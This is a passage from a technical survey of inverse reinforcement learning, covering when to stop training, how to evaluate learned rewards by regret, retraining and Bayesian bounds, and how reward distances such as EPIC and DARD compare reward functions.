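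$$\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi}=\frac12\;\Rightarrow\;e^{f}=\pi\;\Rightarrow\;f=\log\pi=\log\pi_E$$

This is the log-probability reward again, which is also the expert's advantage function, as *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) notes. At the junction, f is −0.105 for left and −2.303 for right. Their difference, 2.20, is the correct value of t because nothing happens after the turn. In a maze with many steps, though, the same f can send the agent into a new wall. Fu and colleagues split f into a reward and a shaping term, but the classifier's output depends only on their sum, so it can be exactly one half everywhere even if the split is wrong.

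The learner's own reward, f − log π, is zero for every action at this point. The learner has nothing left to improve, but random variation between batches keeps changing both models.

The classifier's loss is no better as a guide to convergence. When the classifier outputs one half everywhere, its average loss is ln 2, or 0.693. An untrained system can have the same loss if the learner picks left and right equally often and f starts at −0.693 for both. Later, the loss can rise because the learner has improved or because the classifier has got worse. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the classifier easily separates the expert's data from the learner's within a few updates, and uses a gradient penalty to keep the learner's training stable. A low loss at that stage shows that the learner is still easy to tell apart from the expert, but not whether f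 is a good reward.

Fu and colleagues show that the classifier's gradient matches the maximum-likelihood gradient when the learner's policy is optimal for the current f. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) makes the same assumption for its own version of the result. In practice the learner takes a few steps between classifier updates, so its policy is usually not optimal during training. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) states that adversarial training alone does not guarantee that the learned reward agrees with the true one. It adds an error term that compares the learned reward with true rewards for the demonstrated actions. This is sensible when those rewards are available, but finding them is the goal of most IRL problems.

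A more useful test is to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from scratch in the same environment. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) did this with rewards from adversarial IRL in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The normalised score fell from 0.59 during training to 0.10 after retraining on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and from 0.68 to 0.12 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. During training, the reward keeps changing in response to the learner's mistakes, so the learner can learn the task even if no single version of the reward would teach it. Diwan and colleagues similarly attribute the drop to the adversarial reward being only local. They also report that only some of the random seeds retrained to any useful level.

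### What three newer methods guarantee

Three recent methods have proofs about how training progresses. In each round, the algorithm in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) improves the policy by one step instead of solving the whole planning problem. It then samples one expert trajectory and one learner trajectory and uses the difference between them to update the reward weights. The step size is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the planned number of rounds.

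Two averages over a run of K rounds provably shrink in proportion to 1/√K. One is the largest difference in log-probability between the learner's policy and the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, which is the lag that can produce a false zero gradient. The other is the squared length of the likelihood gradient. Because the gradient is squared, halving its typical length takes about 16 times as many rounds by this bound. Neither quantity has to shrink every round, so the last round may be worse than earlier ones. The method approaches the global optimum when the reward is linear, but only a stationary point when the reward is a neural network.

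The proof also assumes that the agent can keep returning to every state under any policy. A maze with a goal that the agent can never leave violates that assumption, unless reaching the goal restarts the episode.

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected log-likelihood of the expert's actions never decreases from one round to the next, as long as the policy is exactly optimal for each reward. The method holds the learner's policy fixed and looks for a reward that widens the gap between the expert's return and the learner's. It then subtracts a penalty from this gain, equal to C times the largest change in any entry of the reward. The result is a lower bound on the new log-likelihood, so a reward that raises the bound also raises the log-likelihood.

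The guarantee that the log-likelihood never decreases is nearly trivial, because the constant C is so large that the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged. If no entry of the reward changes by more than δ, the gain is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 20δ at γ = 0.9. With five actions and rewards no larger than 1, the formula for C gives about 374,000, so the penalty always exceeds the gain. The same is true for any discount factor when there is more than one action. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and, in a footnote, that the bound may already be at a local maximum at the old reward.

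The practical algorithm replaces C with a coefficient that adapts during training, so the proof no longer covers it. With a single expert trajectory on most tasks, it still scored higher than all the baselines on eight of nine simulated robot tasks. Its learning curves were generally steadier than the baselines', though it fluctuated on the harder maze tasks. Its loop ends after a preset number of rounds.

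Diwan and colleagues use an objective that compares the learner's and expert's occupancies, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. They prove that each update moves the reward in a direction that improves the dual objective, which is the value of the matching problem as a function of the reward alone. The reverse KL divergence from the learner's occupancy to the expert's, a measure of mismatch that is zero when they are equal, also falls. Because the proof of improvement only establishes a direction, it strictly applies only to small enough steps. Diwan and colleagues warn that larger steps can speed up training, but without the guarantee.

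Their method also solves the lagging-policy problem. It first takes a tentative reward step of size ε, then finds the best policy within a limited distance of the previous one (a trust region). Diwan and colleagues prove that this policy is exactly soft-optimal, not for the tentative reward, but for the reward from a smaller step, ε/(1 + η), where η measures how strongly the limit held the policy back. With ε = 0.2 and η = 3, the method shrinks the step to 0.05. The reward and the policy then match at the end of every round, without a full planning run.

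In a grid world, where Diwan and colleagues could compute everything exactly, both quantities improved steadily and the method recovered the expert's policy. On the robot tasks, a classifier estimates the occupancy ratio, so the guarantee is only approximate. When they froze the reward and retrained, the score on Ant fell from 0.91 to 0.63. That is much better than the result for adversarial IRL, but still a substantial loss. The learned rewards also did better than the baselines' when the dynamics changed. The published pseudocode still ends with "until converged", so the user has to choose a tolerance.

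### Optimisation error and sampling error

Further training reduces optimisation error, the distance between the current reward and the best reward for these demonstrations, but not sampling error. Sampling error arises because another set of demonstrations from the same expert would give a different best reward. If the 90% expert passes the junction 100 times, the observed rate of left turns has a standard error of 0.03, and the estimate of t has a standard error of about 0.33. Stopping at a gap of 0.003 adds about 0.03 to the error in t. A tolerance of 0.000001 would lengthen training without noticeably improving the estimate.

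*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, shows how sampling error shrinks with the number of trajectories, n, when rewards are linear. It measures error by the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, which is the average log-probability per trajectory that the fitted policy loses relative to the expert's own. The bound on how much this divergence exceeds that of the best reward in the chosen class falls in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n in earlier IRL results. With 100 times as much data, the new bound becomes 100 times smaller, while the earlier bounds become only 10 times smaller.

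If each action has only one possible outcome and some reward in the class is correct, the average excess loss from fitting d weights to n trajectories is about d/(2n) when n is large. Ten weights and 500 trajectories give 0.01. There is little point in reducing the excess loss left by the optimiser far below that. For a convex loss and weight vectors of length at most B, this remaining excess is at most 2B times the length of the gradient. With B = 10 and a gradient of length 0.0001, it is at most 0.002, which is small enough compared with 0.01.

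They also prove that no method can beat the 1/n rate for the weights in this setting. Even when the true weights are known to lie in a small neighbourhood, every method's worst-case curvature-weighted squared error is at least a constant times d/n, with probability at least one half. The upper bounds hold only once n is large enough, and the required n grows when the demonstrations barely determine some direction in weight space. If no reward in the class fits the expert, there is a third error that neither more training nor more data will remove.

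Behavioural cloning achieves the same 1/n rate when the policy has a simple form with d weights. So within one environment, IRL needs fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning only if the reward is simpler to describe than the policy.

On a slippery floor, the log-likelihood and the feature-matching loss differ slightly, so the choice of which to monitor also matters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the feature-matching loss is convex for linear rewards, while the negative log-likelihood of the observed actions is not convex in general. The two may also reach their best values at slightly different reward weights.

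### Choosing the planning horizon

The discount factor also affects sampling error, even though most IRL methods treat it as known. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) tested whether a lower discount factor, and so a shorter horizon, than the expert's could give a better result. The experts planned with a discount factor of 0.99 in four kinds of grid task, including a 10 × 10 grid with four goals and a 15 × 15 grid with six. For each data set, Xu and colleagues drew 20 discount factors below 0.99, learned a reward with each from 80% of the demonstrated state-action pairs, and kept the discount factor that gave the fewest wrong actions on the other 20%.

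The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data. The factor chosen by cross-validation led to fewer errors over the whole grid than 0.99 did, and nearly as few as the best factor found by checking every state. It was high when data were very scarce, fell as data increased, then rose again.

Their error bound has two terms. The first accounts for errors in the reward and grows with the discount factor. The second accounts for planning too short-sightedly and shrinks as the discount factor approaches the expert's. The bound is too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first term has a factor of 20,000, although the largest possible loss is 100 times the maximum reward.

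Xu and colleagues explain the first term by saying that a longer horizon makes more policies possible, which makes overfitting easier. That cannot be true when the reward can be set separately for every state and action, because assigning 1 to a policy's actions and 0 to all others makes that policy optimal at any discount factor. The experimental result does not depend on this explanation, but it covers only the maze used for the demonstrations. If a new wall puts the goal 30 steps away, a reward of 1 at the goal has a discounted value of 0.74 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.04 with a discount factor of 0.9. The horizon that best fits the demonstrations may therefore be too short for the detour.

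### When the convergence flag is wrong

Software often reports convergence as a yes-or-no flag. The documentation for econirl version 0.0.4 compares these flags with the accuracy of the fitted policies on its 8 × 8 grid, over three runs of 500 trajectories. It measures accuracy by total variation, which is 0 for identical choice probabilities and 1 for completely different ones. For example, if a policy goes left 90% of the time instead of 50%, the distance is 0.4.

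| Method | Runs flagged as converged | Average distance from the true policy |
|---|---|---|
| NFXP, an econometric method | 3 of 3 | 0.0004 |
| UFXP, an econometric method | 0 of 3 | 0.0388 |
| f-IRL, which matches state visits | 3 of 3 | 0.0509 |
| Behavioural cloning | 3 of 3 | 0.1298 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 0 of 3 | 0.3632 |
| The same with a neural reward | 3 of 3 | 0.3986 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0 of 3 | 0.6152 |
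| IQ-Learn, which derives the reward from Q values | 3 of 3 | 0.6165 |

The convergence flags are wrong in both directions. IQ-Learn's flag indicated convergence in every run, although its policy was the least accurate. UFXP's flag never indicated convergence, although UFXP was more accurate than every IRL method in the table. Each method sets its own flag, so the flags may not mean the same thing across methods. Behavioural cloning's error of 0.13 is probably mostly sampling error, since every trajectory starts in the same corner and many cells have few or no visits.

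These figures date from June 2026. The stable econirl documentation has a shorter table that leaves out UFXP and IQ-Learn, the two clearest failures, but its remaining figures are the same.

A run can also settle on a reward that is the same everywhere. In econirl's *Simulation Study* of f-IRL, a version with action-dependent rewards ended with a difference of 0.000 between its highest and lowest rewards, which an automatic check detected. econirl's *Simulation Study* of IQ-Learn includes a coverage check on a tiny data set that contains only one of three states and one of six state-action pairs. The check rejects the run for use in changed environments even when every other measure passes.

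### A stopping procedure

1. Before training, fix the form of the reward, the discount factor, and a penalty or cap on the weights. Set aside some whole trajectories, because steps from the same trip are too alike for a fair test.
2. In each round, check that the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward. If more planning changes it noticeably, the gradient is not yet reliable.
3. Continue until the feature gap is about a tenth of the standard error of the expert's feature totals. For a neural reward, use the gradient and treat a small value as a stationary point only.
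4. Tighten the tolerance a hundredfold and train on. If the weights keep growing, the data do not limit them, and the penalty or the tolerance is setting their size.
5. Keep the version with the best held-out log-likelihood, once several further evaluations have failed to improve it. Check that its reward is not flat.
6. Repeat with several seeds and compare the policies, then the weights that the demonstrations can determine. Look at each run separately, because an average can hide one that collapsed.
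7. Freeze the reward and train a new policy from scratch in the same environment. If it does much worse than the policy from training, reject the reward. For adversarial IRL, use this test to choose between saved versions, and ignore the classifier's loss.

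## Comparing the learned reward's policy with the expert's

Once training has stopped, people usually judge a learned reward by the policy it produces. In the table below, J(π) is the expected true return of a policy π, π* is the best policy for the true reward, π_E is the expert's policy, and π̂ is the policy optimised for the learned reward.

| Measure | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
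| Regret | $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$ | The true reward |
| Normalised regret | $\dfrac{J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{random}})}$ | The true reward |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_a\lvert\hat\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\rvert$, averaged over states | The expert's action probabilities |
| Action agreement | Share of expert actions that are also π̂'s most likely action | Demonstrations |
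| Held-out log-likelihood | $\tfrac1N\sum_i\log\hat\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ | Demonstrations not used in training |
| Feature-expectation error | $\lVert\mu(\hat\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\rVert$, where μ stands for a policy's feature expectations | Demonstrations and the dynamics |
| Route overlap | Cells on both routes divided by cells on either | Demonstrations and the dynamics |

With one feature per state and action, the feature-expectation error is the gap between the two policies' occupancies.

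### Regret

Raw regret is hard to interpret because doubling every reward doubles it. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) therefore divides regret by the difference in expected return between the best policy and a uniformly random one. A score of 0 means the learned policy is as good as the best policy, and 1 means it is no better than random.

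The learned table of advantages has a regret of 0 in the two-corridor training maze and 0.9 after the wall moves, so measuring regret only in the training maze would miss the failure. Divided by the best return, regret is 0 in the first maze and 1 in the second. Divided by the gap between the best return and a random policy's return, it is 0 and about 2.4. An agent that moves at random would eventually reach the goal and earn 0.52 on average, so in the second maze using the learned reward is much worse than moving at random with no reward.

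Rewards that depend only on the state can fail in the same way. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, so its regret is zero. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Regret can also be low because the choice of policy makes little difference in the environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same return, so every reward has zero regret.

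Regret can be positive even when the reward is exactly right. At the junction where the expert goes left 90% of the time, the left road is worth 2.20 more than the right under the true reward, so the soft-optimal policy for that reward loses 0.22 per visit on average by sometimes going right. Villin and colleagues avoid this by counting the entropy bonus in both returns. Another solution is to have both policies always take the best action in each state.

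Arora and Doshi recommend inverse learning error, a measure similar to regret. It is the distance between the values of the expert's policy and the learner's under the true reward. Because it is a distance, it also penalises a learner for doing better than an expert who makes mistakes. Regret avoids this problem by comparing the learner with the best policy.

### Measures based on the expert's behaviour

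The other measures in the table don't need the true reward, but each can look good when the reward is wrong.

In the training maze, the total variation distance between the log-probability reward's policy and the expert's is zero, yet this reward fails when a wall moves. Averaging the distance over states can also hide a serious error. If a policy is right in 48 cells and completely wrong in one, its average distance is about 0.02, but if that cell is the only way to the goal, the agent never gets there. Arora and Doshi make the same objection to comparing policies state by state.

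Action agreement doesn't measure how strongly the expert prefers an action. At the same junction, a learned difference of 0.1 and one of 10 both make left the better road, so both match 90% of the expert's choices. As in the earlier toll example, the two would lead to very different behavior if the left road became less attractive.

Held-out log-likelihood reflects the strength of a preference, but easy steps can dominate the average. Suppose a route has 95 corridor steps, which the model predicts with 99% probability, and five junctions, where it gives each of two turns a 50% probability. The average is −0.044 per step, the same as if the model had given every step a probability of about 96%, although it has learned nothing about which way the expert turns. Scoring the junctions separately would show this.

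Theory gives a reason to take likelihood seriously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2024 result about the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to whole trajectories. Under maximum likelihood, this distance shrinks at the same 1/n rate as the KL divergence if the class of policies contains the expert's and is simple enough to learn. A small distance limits the loss of return even under an unknown reward, but only in the training environment.

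Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tighten Abbeel and Ng's bound on the loss of return. If the absolute values of the true weights add up to 1 and the expert is optimal, regret can't exceed the largest gap in any single feature. The bound is valid but can rank policies badly. They recorded 100 steps of safe driving in a simulator and compared it with three policies:

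| Policy | Collisions | Bound from feature gap | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The safe policy looks worst when policies are ranked by feature gap. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so a policy that keeps to the right has very different lane totals from the demonstrator's, and collisions are too infrequent to outweigh that difference. The Bayesian bound, explained below, ranks the policies correctly because it also depends on which actions the demonstrator chose in each situation.

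Route overlap has a similar weakness. Two 40-cell routes that differ in one cell have an overlap of 95%, even if that cell contains the one hazard the expert was avoiding. Overlap can also understate how good a route is, since two equally good corridors may share almost no cells. These measures penalise different mistakes, so they can disagree about which method is best, as they do for Arctic shipping routes.

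### Retraining from scratch

The score also depends on which policy one tests. As the results on Ant and Hopper showed, a policy trained alongside an adversarial reward can do well even if the final reward is poor. The retraining test therefore freezes the learned reward, discards that policy, uses the frozen reward to train a new one from random starting weights, and scores the new policy by the true reward.

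Gleave and colleagues did this for adversarial IRL in a simulated maze where a point mass must get around a wall. With a state-only reward, the policy trained alongside the reward scored −5.43, but fresh policies trained on the frozen reward averaged −27.3 in the same maze. With a reward that could depend on actions, the corresponding scores were −5.05 and −30.7. Fresh policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.19. All the averages for fresh policies cover nine seeds. The reinforcement learning algorithm probably didn't cause the low scores, because it also did well on two rewards learned from other kinds of data, scoring −5.47 and −5.57. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversarial rewards were reasonable only for the moves the original policy made, and a new policy starts with different ones.

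In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectory segments. On Half-Cheetah, training the original policy for longer improved it but made new policies worse. After the extra training, most of the comparisons showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model then had too little data on the progression from bad running to good, which a new policy has to learn.

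Another experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inside room. The original policies rarely went outside, so the learned reward could be wrongly high there. With a single reward network, some fresh policies earned almost no true return. When the reward was the average of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about equally well with one network or five, so testing only them would have missed the difference.

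A retraining test needs several controls:

- A policy trained on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps. If this scores badly too, the test says little about the learned reward.
- A random policy, which provides the scale for normalised regret.
- A copy of the expert's policy, made by behavioural cloning. If the learned reward can't beat it in a changed environment, there was no benefit in inferring a reward.
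- Several seeds for both the reward and the policy. McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards at each setting on Half-Cheetah and trained five new policies on each. Repeating only the policy training would miss variation between rewards.
- A second optimiser, to distinguish a bad reward from a failed search.

Any test that scores a trained policy can confuse faults in the reward with faults in the policy search, which is why a second optimiser is needed. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) makes the same point. Exact planning removes the problem in a small maze. In larger environments, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm gives some protection, though both algorithms may fail. Reward distances avoid policy training.

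Scoring every policy by the learned reward also helps show whether the search or the reward is at fault. If the fresh policy earns less learned reward than the expert's policy, the search failed to find the best policy for that reward. If it earns more learned reward but much less true reward, the learned reward is wrong. The learned table fails in this second way, because in the changed maze it gives more reward for pushing against the wall than for walking to the goal.

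The length of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes training new policies on rewards that had been corrected using feedback. Longer training improved the results in a simulation of pandemic policy, but in a simulation of glucose monitoring, the policy got worse when it was trained for many more steps than the reward learning had used. The paper recommends using the same number of steps for policy training as for reward learning. That is reasonable for getting a good policy, but a test of the reward should also include a longer run, because someone may later optimise the reward harder.

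### Bounding regret when the true reward is unknown

Outside simulations, nobody can compute regret directly. Bayesian IRL can estimate how large it might be. It starts with a prior probability for each possible reward R and updates it with the demonstrations D:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(\beta Q^*_R(s,b)\big)}$$

Here Q* is the return from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the expert chooses better actions. The resulting posterior is a distribution over rewards. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from it by repeatedly proposing small changes to the weights, and is more likely to accept changes that fit the data better.

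Brown and Niekum use these samples to bound regret. They treat each sampled reward as the true one and compute the policy's regret under it. The 95th percentile of these values is the 95% value at risk. If it is 0.2, the posterior gives a 95% probability that the regret is at most 0.2.

Trinh and colleagues use this bound to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. Their algorithm works as follows:

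1. Collect a demonstration, consisting of one state and the expert's action there, and update the posterior.
2. Draw N rewards by MCMC, and plan a policy for the most probable reward.
3. For each sampled reward, compute the true return that the best policy, the robot's policy and a random policy would have if that reward were correct. Combine them into a normalised regret.
4. Sort the N regrets and take one slightly above the chosen percentile, to allow for sampling error.
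5. If this value is at or below a threshold ε, stop. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration.

With 1,000 samples, a 95% value at risk and 95% confidence in the estimate, the fourth step takes the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th. This margin assumes independent samples. Successive MCMC samples are correlated, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Their other definition of sufficiency is for a robot that already has a working policy. It asks whether the new policy is better than this baseline by a chosen percentage:

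$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{robot}})-J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{J(\pi_{\text{base}})}$$

Since more improvement is better, the robot uses a low percentile of the sampled values and stops when that percentile exceeds the threshold. As written, the formula works only if the baseline has a positive return. In a maze with step penalties, raising the return from −10 to −5 would count as an improvement of −50%.

The regret rule was tested in grids, a driving task and two tasks with continuous states, and compared with two simpler rules. One declares the demonstrations sufficient when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other when the policy matches every demonstration in a held-out set. The rules were scored by F1, which is 1 if the robot declares the demonstrations sufficient exactly when they are. On the grids and driving, the regret rule scored close to 1 at every threshold from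 0.1 to 0.5, and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Its F1 scores were not significantly different from the held-out rule's.

The unchanged-policy rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations on those tasks but was much less accurate. Trinh and colleagues explain that a policy may stop changing only because consecutive demonstrations contain similar information.

Older guarantees are far too loose for this purpose. Abbeel and Ng's bound would require about 1.6 million demonstrations at a threshold of 0.1 and about 65,000 at 0.5. The baseline-improvement rule had F1 scores between 0.95 and 1.00. Its scores on the grids and driving fell as the required improvement rose, because the bound is conservative and excluded some policies that were already good enough.

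In a study with 11 people, the regret rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the other rules. Participants rated its policies higher on average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The bound depends on the assumed model of the expert. In simulations by Trinh and colleagues, the rate of false declarations of sufficiency stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Brown and Niekum tested experts who acted at random one step in five. With β set to 50, which treats the expert as nearly perfect, the bound was often lower than the actual regret. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds.

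The bound also applies only to the environment in which it is computed, and Trinh and colleagues compute theirs where the demonstrations take place. In the two-corridor training maze, the learned table's policy has zero regret under both the table and the true reward, so a posterior split between them gives a bound of zero. But because the posterior is over rewards, one can recompute the bound with the new maze's dynamics. There, the same policy has a regret of 0.9 under the true reward. If the posterior gives each reward a probability of one half, the 95% value at risk rises to 0.9. Recomputing the bound gives this warning only if the prior includes the true reward, and more demonstrations in the first maze may not change how the posterior is split between the two rewards.

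### Asking for the most useful demonstrations

The robot can also choose where the next demonstration starts. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes the state from which the policy's value at risk is highest. Using this rule, Trinh and colleagues needed about 13% fewer demonstrations. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that a decision much later on the route may cause the high regret from that state, and a demonstration there would be more informative.

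Their own method looks for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. For each state and action, it sorts how much better the action might be than the policy's choice into three categories: no better, slightly better, or better by at least ε(1 − γ). It then requests the demonstration expected to be most informative about these categories.

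Bajgar and colleagues prove that this method reaches the PAC condition after a finite expected number of demonstrations, even when the expert makes mistakes. The number is finite because the initial uncertainty is finite and, while the condition is unmet, some state always offers at least a minimum amount of information. The proof assumes that the dynamics and β are known. The bound on the number of demonstrations is too loose for planning. For a maze with 49 cells and five actions, with γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 2 trillion. In their experiments on a 10 × 10 grid with the same β, ε and δ, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the condition within 50 single-action demonstrations, and its true regret reached zero.

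In that grid, which had only two starting cells, the queries that gave the most information about the reward were not the ones that reduced regret fastest. To reduce regret, the robot only has to learn which action is better, not how much better. For example, a few demonstrations may show that the expert walks round lava, which is enough for zero regret while the detour is short. If a new wall makes the detour 30 steps longer, the right choice depends on how bad the lava is, which the robot didn't need to learn before the wall was added.

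## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A policy depends on only part of a reward, so a robot's learned reward can produce zero regret and still be wrong about how bad the lava is. When the true reward is known, as in benchmarks, one can compare the learned reward with it directly. This avoids confusing a bad reward with a failed policy search, and it can cover moves that the training maze doesn't allow. It is also fast. Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons among five hand-written rewards for a simple simulated task. A quick version of their distance took 17 seconds, and they estimate that training policies with three seeds per reward would have taken about four hours.

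### Why raw correlation misleads

Subtracting one reward from the other is a poor way to compare them because the result depends on scale. Doubling a reward doesn't change any decisions, but the doubled reward can differ greatly from the original. A tiny reward and its negative are almost equal, yet they rank policies in opposite order.

Correlation solves the problem of scale. The Pearson distance converts a correlation ρ into a number between 0 and 1:

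$$D_\rho(X,Y)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho(X,Y)}{2}}$$

The Pearson distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the distance, but potential shaping does.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent chooses the next state. The reward is 1 for moving to B and 0 for moving to A, and the discount factor is 0.9. We then shape the reward with a potential of 0 at A and 2 at B.

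| Move | Reward | Shaped reward | Either reward with shaping removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Under both rewards, the best policy is to go to B and stay there. But if all four moves count equally, the correlation between the two rewards is only about 0.81, which gives a distance of about 0.31. With a potential of −2 at B instead, the correlation would be −0.37.

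Shaping can also make opposite rewards look alike. For example, one reward might give 1 for moving to B and another −1. If both are shaped with a potential of 10 at B, the shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.99, although the best policy is to stay in B under the first and in A under the second.

Comparing the returns of whole trajectories removes the effect of shaping if the trajectories are long and all start in the same state. Gleave and colleagues found that, with random starts, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

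### Removing the shaping first

Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) converts each reward to a standard form before correlating:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S and S' are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and A is a random action. A potential Φ adds γΦ(s') to the reward for entering s' and subtracts Φ(s') from every reward for leaving s'. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s' therefore cancels γΦ(s'). Subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels the Φ(s) term in the same way, and the final term removes the constant that remains.

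Under the shaped reward, the average reward is −0.6 for leaving B, 1.4 for leaving A and 0.4 overall. The standard form of the reward for moving from A to B is 2.8 + 0.9 × (−0.6) − 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5. As the table shows, the original reward reduces to the same four numbers, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.

In larger environments, the calculation uses samples:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, which determines how much each transition counts. Draw a batch of transitions from it.
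2. Draw a second batch of states and actions, and use it to estimate the averages in the formula.
3. Convert both rewards to the standard form on the first batch.
4. Compute the Pearson distance between the results.

If the coverage includes every transition, an EPIC distance of 0 means that the rewards differ only by shaping, an added constant and positive rescaling, so they have the same optimal policies under any dynamics. Gleave and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid of two rewards that have an EPIC distance of 0.27 but the same optimal policy when moves are certain. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy for one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff, which has a penalty of 4. Comparing the policies only where moves are certain would not have shown this difference.

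### Results in a maze with a moved wall

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts transfer in their point-mass maze. They learned rewards in one maze, measured each reward's distance from the true one there, and trained new policies in that maze and in another where the wall had moved. Policies trained in the first maze run straight into the wall in the second. The table gives distances under two kinds of coverage, the expert's trajectories and a mixture of expert and random actions. Higher (less negative) returns are better.

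| Reward | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, training maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true reward labels | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
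| "Mirage" | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, the distance separates the rewards that work from those that don't, but it doesn't rank the ones that work. The reward learned from preferences did better in the new maze than the true reward, probably because the policy search could use it more easily. The comparison is also weak evidence about IRL in general, because the two successful methods learned from labels that came from the true reward, which is not available in IRL.

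Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the distance misleading. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The expert almost never goes there, so under expert coverage Mirage looks as accurate as the true reward, but a policy trained on it fails completely. The mixed coverage reveals the problem because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and the random actions take it off the direct path.

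They recommend covering all plausible transitions for this reason. For someone testing transfer, that includes transitions that are possible only in the new maze.

### Impossible transitions

EPIC averages rewards over transitions between every pair of states. In a 49-cell maze where each action leads to one cell, 48 of every 49 of these transitions are impossible. A neural network not trained on the impossible transitions can assign them any reward, and these rewards affect the distance.

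Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the dynamics to choose more realistic transitions:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

The formula resembles EPIC's, but S' is now a state the agent can reach from s in one step, and S'' is one it can reach from s' in one step. Only the last term still pairs states that the agent may not be able to move between in one step. In a grid, those two states are at most three steps apart.

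They compared the two distances on Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. These are the results with random-action coverage:

| Task and reward | EPIC | DARD | True return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, fitted to reward labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Balls, learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
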